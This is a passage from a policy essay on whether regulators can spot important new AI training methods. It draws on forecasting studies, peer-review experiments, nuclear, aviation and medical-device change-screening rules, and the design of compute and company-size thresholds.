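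With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so they may have some skill that the test was too small to show. They spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement, and a regulator could give its reviewers much longer. Wen and colleagues also describe the pairs as a challenging subset. The ideas in a pair came from the same paper and may often have differed by only a few points, and a difference that small is harder to judge than a very large one.

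Language models did no better at first. GPT-4.1 was right about half the time, but after Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for relevant papers, it got 64.4% of the experts' pairs right and 77% of a full set of 1,585. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which it could not have read about, it got 63.6% right. Testing each of those ideas in practice took 103 hours, almost 700 times as long as the experts took to guess, but it produced an actual result.

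More recent models predict better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five of them a working program, its score and a proposed change to the code, and asked for the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 changes, but its predictions captured only about half of the variation in the results. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help researchers decide what to try first but can't yet replace the experiments.

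Some error in forecasting a method's score is unavoidable. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments from their own study nine times each, with different random starting points. The scores varied, so even a forecaster who knew everything about a method would miss by some margin. They estimate that AI models' forecasts have closed about half the gap between the error of a simple guess (that the next score will equal the last) and this minimum error.

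### When two committees judge the same papers

A regulator would probably set up a panel rather than rely on one person's guess. Research conferences have used similar panels for decades. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice checked whether a different panel would have reached the same decisions.

In 2014, the conference received 1,678 papers, and its two organisers, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of them to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 25.9%.

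The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of them. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35% of them, so the committees shared some ability to judge papers. But one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that, for 24 papers, the reviewers within each committee were unanimous but the two committees reached opposite views. In *The Review Lottery* (2026), a simulation based on another large conference produced a disagreement rate very close to the 2021 figure.

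Two lesser-known results from 2021 come from tasks closer to a regulator's. In choosing the very best papers for special attention, one committee picked 29 and the other 25, and they agreed on only three. Reviewers could also flag papers that raised ethical concerns, much as a regulator might flag a method for review. One set of reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other 22, and again only three were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues say reviewers were unsure which papers to flag, so clearer instructions might have helped.

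Two committees could agree on the wrong papers, so Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often the 2014 papers had been cited seven years later. Reviewers' scores didn't predict citations among the 414 accepted papers they traced, but higher scores did go with more citations among the 680 rejected papers they traced. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

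This is partly encouraging for a regulator. A panel could probably discard many changes that will fail, but it would have more trouble ranking the promising ones, which is the ranking it would most want.

The comparison is limited because reviewers were judging a paper's quality, including its originality and argument, and nobody had asked them to predict its effect on a large model. Citations also measure popularity among researchers rather than gains in capability. Still, the researchers themselves weren't much more certain of their work's worth. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about the relative merits about a third of the time.

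### A thousand changes a year

Important changes are also rare, which would be a problem even for a skilled panel. The following numbers are made up to illustrate this, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose the leading companies make 1,000 changes to their methods in a year, and 10 of them are important enough to need review. A regulator screens all 1,000. It flags 80% of the important ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

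- It flags 0.8 × 10 = 8 important changes.
- It misses the other 2.
- It raises 0.1 × 990 = 99 false alarms.

The regulator now has 107 flagged changes, and only about one in 13 is important. It needs the reviews to find out which. The screen is right about most changes, but most of its flags are still wrong because unimportant changes far outnumber important ones.

This screen is assumed to be more accurate than reviewing at NeurIPS, where two committees judged some of the same papers in 2021. If one committee's decisions are treated as correct, the other accepted about half of the papers it should have accepted and 15% of those it should have rejected. At those rates, a screen of the 1,000 changes would catch 5 of the 10 important ones and wrongly flag about 148 others. The analogy is loose, because many papers were borderline and a really important method might stand out more.

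The regulator could demand more evidence before flagging a change. Suppose this stricter screen flags half of the important changes and only 1% of the rest. The table also gives the number of specialists needed for the reviews, assuming each review takes one specialist three weeks and a specialist works 46 weeks a year.

| | Important changes flagged | Important changes missed | False alarms | Specialists needed |
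|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7 |
| Stricter screen | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten times as many changes, 100 important | 80 | 20 | 990 | 70 |
| Ten times as many changes, still 10 important | 8 | 2 | 999 | 66 |

The stricter screen saves a lot of work, and a third of its alarms are correct, but it misses half of the changes the regulator wants to find. Which screen is better depends on how bad a miss would be. Missing five changes may be fine if a miss only means that a model is somewhat better than expected when the regulator tests it, but even two are too many if a miss means that a small company can train a dangerous model that nobody tests.

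The bottom two rows show what might happen if AI systems take over much of the research. A tenfold increase is plausible. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt at a task, including the chips, while a human expert cost $9,123. A company could therefore pay for 32 attempts by the model for the price of one by an expert.

If the important changes also increase tenfold, the regulator misses 20 a year and needs 70 specialists, about twice the staff of the European Commission's evaluation unit. If AI systems mostly produce small adjustments, the number of important changes stays at 10, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Reviewers who find nothing 99 times out of 100 are likely to stop looking carefully. In either case, each review still takes three weeks, while changes arrive ten times as fast.

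AI systems could also do some of the screening to reduce the workload, but they would need to be very accurate. For even half of its flags to be correct in the original example, a screen that catches 8 of the 10 important changes could wrongly flag no more than 8 of the other 990, or 0.8%.

### What the developer can do that a reviewer can't

Much of the evidence suggests that researchers share this difficulty, which Larks blamed on the competence of regulators. The experts who did no better than chance were active researchers, and the committees that agreed on three top papers were made up of people who write such papers. OpenAI's own scientists published the mistaken scaling rule. A regulator that hired all of these people would have some of the best judges available, and they would still often be wrong about a method they had only read about.

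A developer can run the experiment instead of relying on reading, then run a larger one if the first looks promising. It also has the records of earlier experiments, which seem to help more than general knowledge does in predicting results. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the first fifth of a training run and asked them to predict the rest. When the models were predicting how the training error would fall, adding records of related runs cut their prediction errors by 39%. Letting them search the literature and use other tools helped little. *rTaste* (2026) similarly found that AI systems forecast the outcomes of small experiments no better after doing their own reading and searching.

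This suggests that some of the regulator's disadvantage comes from being outside the company. A reviewer inside, with the same logs and some chips, might do nearly as well as the company's own researchers, while even a brilliant outsider with a two-page summary probably wouldn't. Yet none of the forecasters that Zhao and colleagues tested could reliably predict which runs would fail, though they had the settings, the code and the start of the run.

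Larks was probably right that regulators would judge new algorithms badly, but mostly because anyone in their position would find it hard. Higher salaries and better recruitment would help a regulator read code and recognise old ideas under new names, but they would help much less with predicting what a method will do in a run a hundred thousand times larger than any trial.

But a regulator only needs to notice the very large effects, which should be the easiest to see. It doesn't need to pick the better of two similar ideas or explain why a method works. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of a decade's gains to two changes, so there may not be many such changes to find. Bansal and colleagues found that every model they tested predicted more accurately whether a change would help or hurt when they left out changes with small effects. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, two AI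 models read descriptions of code changes that had not yet taken effect and ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly. Picking whichever run was ahead at the time was right for only 46% of the pairs.

The reply works well for effects that have already appeared in a trial of reasonable size, as they had in o1's scores, but less well for predicting effects before such a trial. All five models in Bansal and colleagues' study underestimated large changes, and even the best typically predicted only about 60% of the true effect. A method like B in the invented example also has no large effect until somebody tries it at a large scale, and the company will usually be the first to do that.

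A watch for large effects would also miss gains that arrive in small pieces. The engineer's twelve lines saved 5%, and no sensible regulator would open a review for that. But if the company makes twenty such changes in a year and the savings multiply, the compute it needs falls to

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

of what it was. In practice the total would probably be smaller, because improvements often overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, the gain was 7.9 times, although multiplying the separate gains had given 21.7. Even so, the company could end the year with a much more efficient way to train models without having made a single change that a reviewer would have flagged.

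## How nuclear, aviation and medical regulators screen novel changes

Owners of nuclear plants and makers of airliners and medical devices also change their designs constantly, and their regulators have had decades to work out which changes to review. In the four American cases below, the regulator rarely looks for novel changes itself. Usually the company first uses a written test to decide whether a change needs review, and the regulator checks some of those decisions.

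| Field | Who decides first | Main question | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | The operator | Could the change make accidents more likely, worse or of a new kind? | Government inspectors, on a sample |
| Airliners | The aviation regulator, relying on what the manufacturer tells it | Does a new feature fall outside the existing safety rules? | The regulator and manufacturer's employees acting for it |
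| Medical devices | The manufacturer | Could the change significantly affect safety or effectiveness? | Government inspectors |
| Gene therapy trials, until 2019 | A committee of outside experts | Is the method or its use new enough for public discussion? | The drug regulator, which reviewed each trial separately |

### Eight criteria for changing a nuclear plant

Before a company can run a reactor, it has to write a safety analysis report. The report describes the plant, the accidents that might happen there and the calculations showing that the plant could cope. A federal rule usually known by its number, 50.59, and set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, then lets the operator change the plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). There are two exceptions. The operator needs approval if the change would alter the technical specifications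 in its licence, or if it would do any of the following:

1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. make possible a type of accident that the report doesn't cover
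6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover
7. exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
8. depart from the report's methods of calculation.

None of these criteria depends on whether the technology is new, though the fifth and sixth cover new ways things might go wrong. A pump could fail one of the eight even if other plants have used it for forty years, and a completely original design could pass them all. The operator therefore doesn't have to decide whether a method is really new or an old one renamed, which was one of the harder steps in reviewing an algorithm.

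The eighth criterion exists because an operator could make a change look safer by calculating its effects differently. A new calculation method is acceptable if the NRC has already approved it for the intended use. An adjustment to an existing method is acceptable if the results are essentially the same or more cautious.

The rule also applies to experiments. If a test would take equipment outside the limits in the safety report, the operator has to apply the eight criteria before running it. A rule for AI methods could also cover experiments, so that review starts before a model is finished.

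The operator first screens a change quickly to see whether the criteria need a full answer and, if they do, writes an evaluation. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), operators carried out about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year. The national total was about 49,000, or 49 times the number of changes in the invented example of a regulator screening AI methods. The NRC could handle this volume because the operators did nearly all the work.

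Inspectors visited each plant every three years to check these decisions. The NRC's guidance allowed them 172 to 212 hours, or about five weeks' work for one person. At the average rates, a plant with two reactors would do about 2,850 screenings and 30 evaluations between visits. In 2009, inspectors at San Onofre, a two-reactor plant in California, looked at 8 evaluations and 15 changes that the operator had screened out. If the operator had wrongly screened out ten changes since the last visit, a random sample of 15 would have had about a 5% chance of including any of them. The NRC tells its inspectors to choose the changes that seem riskiest, which should improve those odds.

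### New steam generators at San Onofre

In 2009, the inspectors did choose the change that mattered. Southern California Edison was replacing the plant's four steam generators, large heat exchangers that use heat from the reactor to make steam for the turbines, at an expected cost of about $680 million. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes, up from 9,350, and weighed 23.6 tons more than the old one. Plants normally replaced their generators without the NRC's approval. By 2014, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under 50.59, and only six had done so after amending their licences.

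Edison's screening of the $680 million replacement found three matters that needed a full evaluation, all of them changes in methods of calculation. For example, its engineers had calculated stresses with a computer program called ABAQUS, while the safety report described using another, ANSYS. The written evaluation therefore covered only calculation methods. Edison marked the first seven criteria "N/A", because they concern physical changes, and answered "no" to the eighth.

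The inspector who checked this evaluation spent two or three days on it. It was about his second inspection of this kind, and he said nobody on his team was an expert in either program. The NRC had no formal course on such inspections. The team reported no problems.

In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators began to leak after 11 months of use. More than 100 tubes in that reactor's generators were badly worn from rubbing against each other, and eight later failed pressure tests. Hardly any radiation escaped, but neither reactor ran again, and Edison closed both in 2013.

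The NRC's inspector general then compared Edison's paperwork with the safety report and found at least 14 changes in calculation methods that the screening had not listed. NRC officials still disagreed about whether Edison should have asked for approval. The leader of the team that investigated the leak thought Edison had not needed to. The acting head of reactor regulation said he couldn't tell, because of possible gaps in the screening. A former deputy regional administrator thought, in hindsight, that Edison should have asked and that the NRC would not have approved the design.

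Three senior NRC officials, Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), defend the rule in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*. They explain that a design error made conditions inside the generators harsher than anyone expected. Edison had not recognised the error, so could not have considered it when applying the eight criteria. They add that 50.59 only determines whether the NRC must review a change, and that operators have a separate duty to check their designs.

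This defence of the rule is reasonable, but it also shows the limits of any screening by the company. A company can answer every question honestly and still be wrong, because it doesn't know what its own design will do. A review by NRC specialists might have caught the error, as the former official believed. But Edison and the manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had missed it with far more time and information than a reviewer would have had.

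The written test's eight criteria also left room for interpretation. The NRC rewrote the criteria in 1999, after it became clear that the industry and the NRC understood the old ones differently. During the San Onofre review, NRC staff found a potentially misleading sentence about changes of method in an industry guide that the NRC had endorsed in 2000. They also found that Edison had wrongly treated the switch to ABAQUS as an adjustment to its old method instead of a new method. The NRC called this a minor violation because it had already approved ABAQUS for similar uses at other plants, but the inspector general pointed out that the rule requires approval for the "intended" use.

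Edison's records at least allowed investigators to reconstruct these decisions years later. Operators must keep a written evaluation showing why a change needed no approval, and must send the NRC a summary of their changes at least every 24 months. But the NRC often didn't read what it received. The NRC Office of the Inspector General looked at 21 recent updates to plants' safety reports and found that staff had reviewed only five within the required 90 days and had taken more than a year to review nine. Only two of those reviews mentioned the summaries of changes. One manager thought another group was reading the summaries, and a second manager thought inspectors used them for something else.

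### Novel features on aircraft

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special conditions* requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write extra safety standards for an aircraft when the ordinary ones are inadequate "because of a novel or unusual design feature". Novelty alone does not trigger this requirement, so an unusual reading light would need no special condition if the ordinary rules for electrical equipment covered it adequately.

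Each special condition applies to one design, so the FAA can allow a new feature without rewriting the rules for every manufacturer. An AI regulator might want a similar power. But the FAA must aim for a level of safety equivalent to what its ordinary rules provide, which is possible only because those rules already exist.

A dispute about lightning shows what can happen after the FAA identifies a novel feature. More than half of Boeing's 787 is carbon-fibre composite, which conducts electricity poorly, and the FAA had set a special condition on lightning protection. Boeing at first put copper foil on part of the wings to spread the current from a strike and keep it from igniting the fuel inside. In late 2018, it decided that the foil was unnecessary. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing removed the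 foil from about 40 sets of wings before the FAA had approved the change.

The FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019 because its experts thought the change increased the risk of fire. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. An FAA official told the committee's staff that by then Boeing could argue that scrapping the wings would cost it millions of dollars. The managers may have been right about the foil. But the FAA already employed people who understood the change and had objected in time, so better recruitment would not have altered the outcome.

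### How Boeing enlarged MCAS

In 2011, Boeing decided to compete with a new Airbus by fitting larger, more efficient engines to its existing 737. The engines made the new version, the 737 MAX, less stable in some situations. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically pushed the nose down when the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle.

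Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as "new or novel", according to Bellamy (2019), a journalist who covered an international review of the aircraft. The software drew on settings from a tanker based on Boeing's 767. The House committee found that in 2013 Boeing tried to keep MCAS from being defined as a new function, because a new function would have raised costs and required more certification work and pilot training.

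Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then added settings for low speeds during flight testing. An aircraft's tail has less effect at low speed, so the software has to move it further to bring the nose down by the same amount. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the international Joint Authorities Technical Review, describes a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

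The managers of the 737 MAX programme approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove every mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA board that assessed pilot training therefore did not fully know what MCAS did.

Boeing knew of several other problems that it did not report to the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". In 2015 and 2016, engineers raised concerns that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that pilots might be unable to counteract it if it activated repeatedly. One of them was an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who acts on the FAA's behalf. No regulation specifically required any of them to tell the FAA about these concerns, and they did not.

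The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

Special conditions might not have caught MCAS even if everybody had been candid. The first version resembled software on an existing aircraft, so an honest assessor could have decided that it wasn't novel. The danger came when Boeing extended it to low speeds and gave it more power. The reviewers found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to reflect these changes and had not updated its safety analysis consistently. A regulator that reviews an AI method once would face the same problem if the company then applied it at a larger scale or combined it with something else.

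The FAA's rule for changed aircraft also contributed. The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft certified in 1967, and the rule required Boeing to reassess only the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. The reviewers concluded that the rule worked for separate changes but handled their cumulative effects badly. An AI company's small savings in compute can add up in the same way.

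### Employees who certify their employer's aircraft

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Most aviation authorities delegate some of their work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that even a lot of delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed involved. But the FAA had too few specialists on the project, and some had little experience of its key technical features. The agency didn't know enough about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate.

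The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and recommended that these employees be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. This protection seems at least as important as a better test for novelty, since people inside Boeing had noticed the single sensor years before the crashes.

The House committee was harsher than the reviewers, blaming "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, while the reviewers came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, but both groups found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS.

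Accounts differ on how far the Boeing 737 MAX broke the rules. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says that relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement, while Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification followed the regulations. The reviewers warned that following every rule doesn't guarantee safety when complex systems can interact in ways nobody foresaw. The FAA set up a separate team of independent experts for the redesigned MCAS, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

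### Medical devices that change after approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies on companies to screen their own changes. Many medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer must make a new submission for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for any major change in its intended use.

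The FDA published flowcharts in 2017, including one for software, to help companies decide whether a change to a device needs a new submission. A company asks, for example, whether the change only restores the device to its approved specification, and whether it introduces a new risk of significant harm. If the company concludes that the change needs no new submission, it records its reasons and keeps them for FDA inspectors.

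Inspectors may find a mistake only after a device has been in use for years. In 2010, Olympus began selling a redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth into the small intestine. Olympus had decided the redesign didn't need a new submission, but the FDA later disagreed. By the time the FDA cleared a modified version in January 2016, investigators had linked the scopes to outbreaks of drug-resistant infections.

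AI devices create more work because manufacturers may want to retrain them often. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks.

Suppose a program looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from newer scanners without another submission, as long as the program still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test images. If the manufacturer wanted the program to look for tumours as well, it would have to go back to the FDA.

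These plans work like Larks's pre-set tests, because the regulator makes most of its judgements before it sees the changed product. They suit routine retraining for one narrow purpose. A company can't write a plan for a method nobody has thought of yet, and a general-purpose model has no single task to set a pass mark for.

### The committee that reviewed gene therapy

The United States asked outside experts to identify what was new in gene therapy proposals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974. Its members included scientists, doctors, lawyers and ethicists. When researchers began proposing to put new genes into patients, the committee discussed their plans in public and advised the NIH on whether to approve them.

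In 1997, the NIH gave up its power to approve these trials and left that decision to the FDA. The committee still read researchers' plans, known as protocols, and sent about a fifth of them to public review. It chose protocols that involved a new way of delivering genes, a new medical use or another issue that deserved public discussion.

This is probably the best precedent for a panel that judges AI methods, and it is some evidence that public bodies can sometimes recognise novelty. But the committee had several advantages. It received a full written protocol before the first patient was treated, it reviewed dozens of protocols a year instead of thousands, and researchers accepted that it would discuss their work in public.

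The committee also could not always foresee what would happen in the trials it selected for discussion. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial that the committee had reviewed publicly. The New York Times reported that the researchers had agreed with the committee to put the modified virus into patients' bloodstreams. The FDA later had them return to their original plan of delivering it directly to the liver. Nobody told the committee, so as with MCAS, some reviewers did not know that the plan had changed. It is not clear that the bloodstream route would have saved Gelsinger.

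As doctors gained experience with gene therapy, the extra review became harder to justify. The FDA and committees at the researchers' own institutions already reviewed every trial. In 2013, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, recommended saving public review for exceptional cases, such as the first human use of a new delivery method with unknown risks. The NIH adopted a narrower system in 2016 and ended its own committee's review of individual trials in 2019.

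### What an AI regulator could copy

An AI regulator could start with written questions about what a change does rather than whether it is new. The engineer who saved 5% of a company's compute with twelve lines of code could record the saving, the run sizes at which it appeared and the abilities the company had tested. If each record took an hour, a company with 475 changes a year would need about 12 working weeks to complete them.

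Inspectors could then check a sample of these records against the company's code and experiments. The sample should include changes the company decided not to evaluate, since a company that wants to avoid review will put its awkward changes in that group. Inspectors could also compare each company's predictions with later results to learn which companies judge their own work well. San Onofre suggests that inspectors need specialist training and more than two or three days to review a large change, and that the regulator must assign someone to read the reports.

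MCAS is also a reason to require a new screening whenever a company uses a method at a much larger scale or for another purpose. The employees who do the screening should be able to contact the regulator directly. Outside auditors could do some of the checking if they are independent of the companies they audit.

The eight nuclear criteria would be much harder to copy. Most of them compare a change with the accidents, limits and calculations in the plant's safety report. AI companies have no agreed list of accidents with estimated frequencies, so nobody could say whether a new training method made one of those accidents "more than minimally" more likely. The criteria may not suit even some new reactors. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* describes NRC guidance for plants whose licences rely more heavily on estimates of accident probability, and says the 50.59 criteria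 "may not readily apply" to them.

Nuclear engineers also agree that a reactor's safety systems must stop the nuclear reaction, cool the fuel and keep radioactive material inside. An operator can often see that a new car park affects none of these functions and that a new pump might. A change to a training program can affect every parameter of a model, and AI researchers have no comparable list of functions to check it against.

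AI methods also change too quickly for inspections every three years or reports every two years. An AI regulator that followed the NRC's timetable could receive its first summary of a method like the one behind o1 long after several companies had started using it.

Regulators in the older fields can also withdraw a dangerous product. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States three days after the second crash, and airlines knew which aircraft the order covered. If researchers publish a dangerous training method, a regulator can stop a company from using it, but it can't recall the method from everyone who has read the paper.

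## Rules that avoid judging the algorithm

Regulators can't withdraw a method once it is published, and they would probably not spot an important one in time. They could instead write rules that don't mention methods and depend on something countable, such as a company's revenue or the share of its chips used for research. They could apply these rules without reading the training code. But most of the data would come from the companies, and people would still have to make some difficult decisions.

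### Lower thresholds for large companies

If better algorithms let leading models stay below 10²⁶ FLOP, as Anthropic says most of its 2026 models did, regulators could lower the threshold, but that would also cover more small companies. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) therefore adds a test of company size. Its rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

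It is unclear whether the framework covers a large company's smaller models. It defines a covered developer, so one large model might bring all the company's models under the rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the same figures in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but writes that the rules should apply only to models above 10²⁵ FLOP. On that reading, a large company could use a new method to train a dangerous model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the rules would not apply to that model.

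The size test is the main reason companies fall outside the rule. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes the 10,000 chips in the worked example about 29 days, or roughly 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs about $17 million, less than 2% of the size test's $1 billion threshold for research spending. A company that spends a billion dollars a year on language models will almost certainly train one with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

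Regulators can check a company's size more easily than its compute, because companies already keep accounts and large ones pay outside auditors to examine them. A company could still misreport how much of its revenue comes from AI. If a search engine uses a language model to choose advertisements, someone has to decide whether the advertising revenue counts as AI revenue. But accountants routinely make similar decisions, and they don't need to know how the model works.

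#### Developers or models

There are also broader reasons to regulate developers instead of individual models. Many of the things a regulator worries about, such as research, poor security and the private use of unreleased systems, happen inside a company before it has a finished model to sell. A rule about the company also avoids arguments over which operations belong to which model. When a company's methods become three times as efficient, its models may fall below a compute threshold, but its research budget doesn't shrink, so a spending threshold would still cover it. Inflation slowly lowers the real value of a dollar threshold, but this brings more companies under the rule.

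LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues against relying on company size alone. It is the legal research institute's comment on a draft report that Governor Newsom commissioned. LawAI agreed with the draft that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, are better than thresholds based on the developer. A threshold should be clear, measurable and related to the risk, and LawAI thinks compute currently meets those conditions best. Company size is measurable, but it's a poor sign of danger. A company could spend $2 billion a year on self-driving car software without training a model that could help someone design a pathogen.

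Anthropic's combination partly answers this objection, because the self-driving company would be exempt unless it also trained a very large model, but it does not help with a small company that trains a dangerous model.

A start-up that spends $400 million a year and has no customers yet could train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times Anthropic's compute threshold, and remain outside the rules. A company that found a much better algorithm might use so little compute that it met neither test. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

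A test with more criteria could cover the start-up. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several signs of size that don't depend on sales: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, or more than 500 staff working on AI. A team of ten talented people with a rented cluster would not meet any of these criteria.

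#### Whom the size test protects

People often suspect large companies of asking for regulation to keep rivals out. A size test weakens this charge because it exempts rivals until they are large themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the proposed thresholds cover only a small number of developers, and Anthropic is one of them.

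The charge is stronger for companies just above the line. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 2% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion spends 0.02%. A company that helps write the definition can also choose one that suits its plans. Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

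Critics complain both that small developers escape and that incumbents benefit, but changing the size test to address one complaint worsens the other. Raising the threshold helps challengers but lets through more of the dangerous models, and lowering it does the reverse. California chose to help challengers by raising the revenue test in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million. Legislators had added the $100 million test to an early version of the bill to spare smaller start-ups, and an analysis published by the California Assembly (2025) that September records the increase. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, still treats which companies the rules should cover as an open question.

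### How quickly a threshold can move

Any compute threshold will go out of date, and LawAI concludes that quick and easy updating should be central to a threshold's design. Governments have chosen very different ways to update their thresholds.

In the European Union, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. The AI Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The European Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The Commission also needs time to gather evidence and write the act, and it doesn't have to start by any particular date.

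Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. The department can't make those changes itself, so the legislature has to pass a bill. As Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out, an ordinary California law passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect the day the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only simple majorities, but takes effect about three months after the session ends.

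Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, changing the definition of covered systems would be slower still. A federal department could propose a new definition, but it would have no effect until Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Joint resolutions normally go to the president, who can veto them.

The table compares these waits with the published estimates of algorithmic progress, which range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and with the illustrative 6-fold rate. Each figure is the factor by which the compute needed for the same capability falls between the day a new threshold is formally proposed and the day it applies.

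| Route | Wait | Progress of 3 a year | 6 a year | 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, no extension | 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| EU delegated act, with extension | 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| California, ordinary bill after the January review | 12 months | 3 | 6 | 60 |
| Congress, if it takes a full two-year term | 24 months | 9 | 36 | 3,600 |

The European procedure easily keeps up at the slowest estimated rate, and California's would too if the legislature acted on every review. Only the European procedure comes close at the fastest rate. The highest estimates may partly measure how fast followers catch up with leaders, so they matter less to a regulator concerned with new capabilities. But a joint resolution looks too slow at any of these rates.

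A regulator can allow for expected progress when setting a compute threshold. If a bill takes a year to pass and methods improve threefold in that time, the legislature could set the threshold at a third of the level it wants today. But it has to know the rate of improvement. Estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year, so the right threshold for next year could be anywhere from a third to a sixtieth of this year's, and people would have to argue about the rate instead.

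Legislators could also write the decline into the law, so that nobody has to vote again. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ and fell by a factor of 3 each year would be

10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

after three years. There is a precedent for automatic changes. California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the vetoed bill of 2024, would have adjusted its dollar amounts every year using the state's consumer price index. But statisticians publish an official figure for inflation and nobody publishes one for algorithmic progress. If the law assumed 3 and the true rate was 6, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

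An automatic decline in the threshold would also leave the regulator with too many models to oversee, because companies keep using more compute. Even with the threshold constant at 10²⁵, Kumar and Manning forecast more than a hundred covered models by the end of 2028. A size test would be almost essential, so that the falling threshold applied only to the same few dozen companies and not to every university with a good computing cluster.

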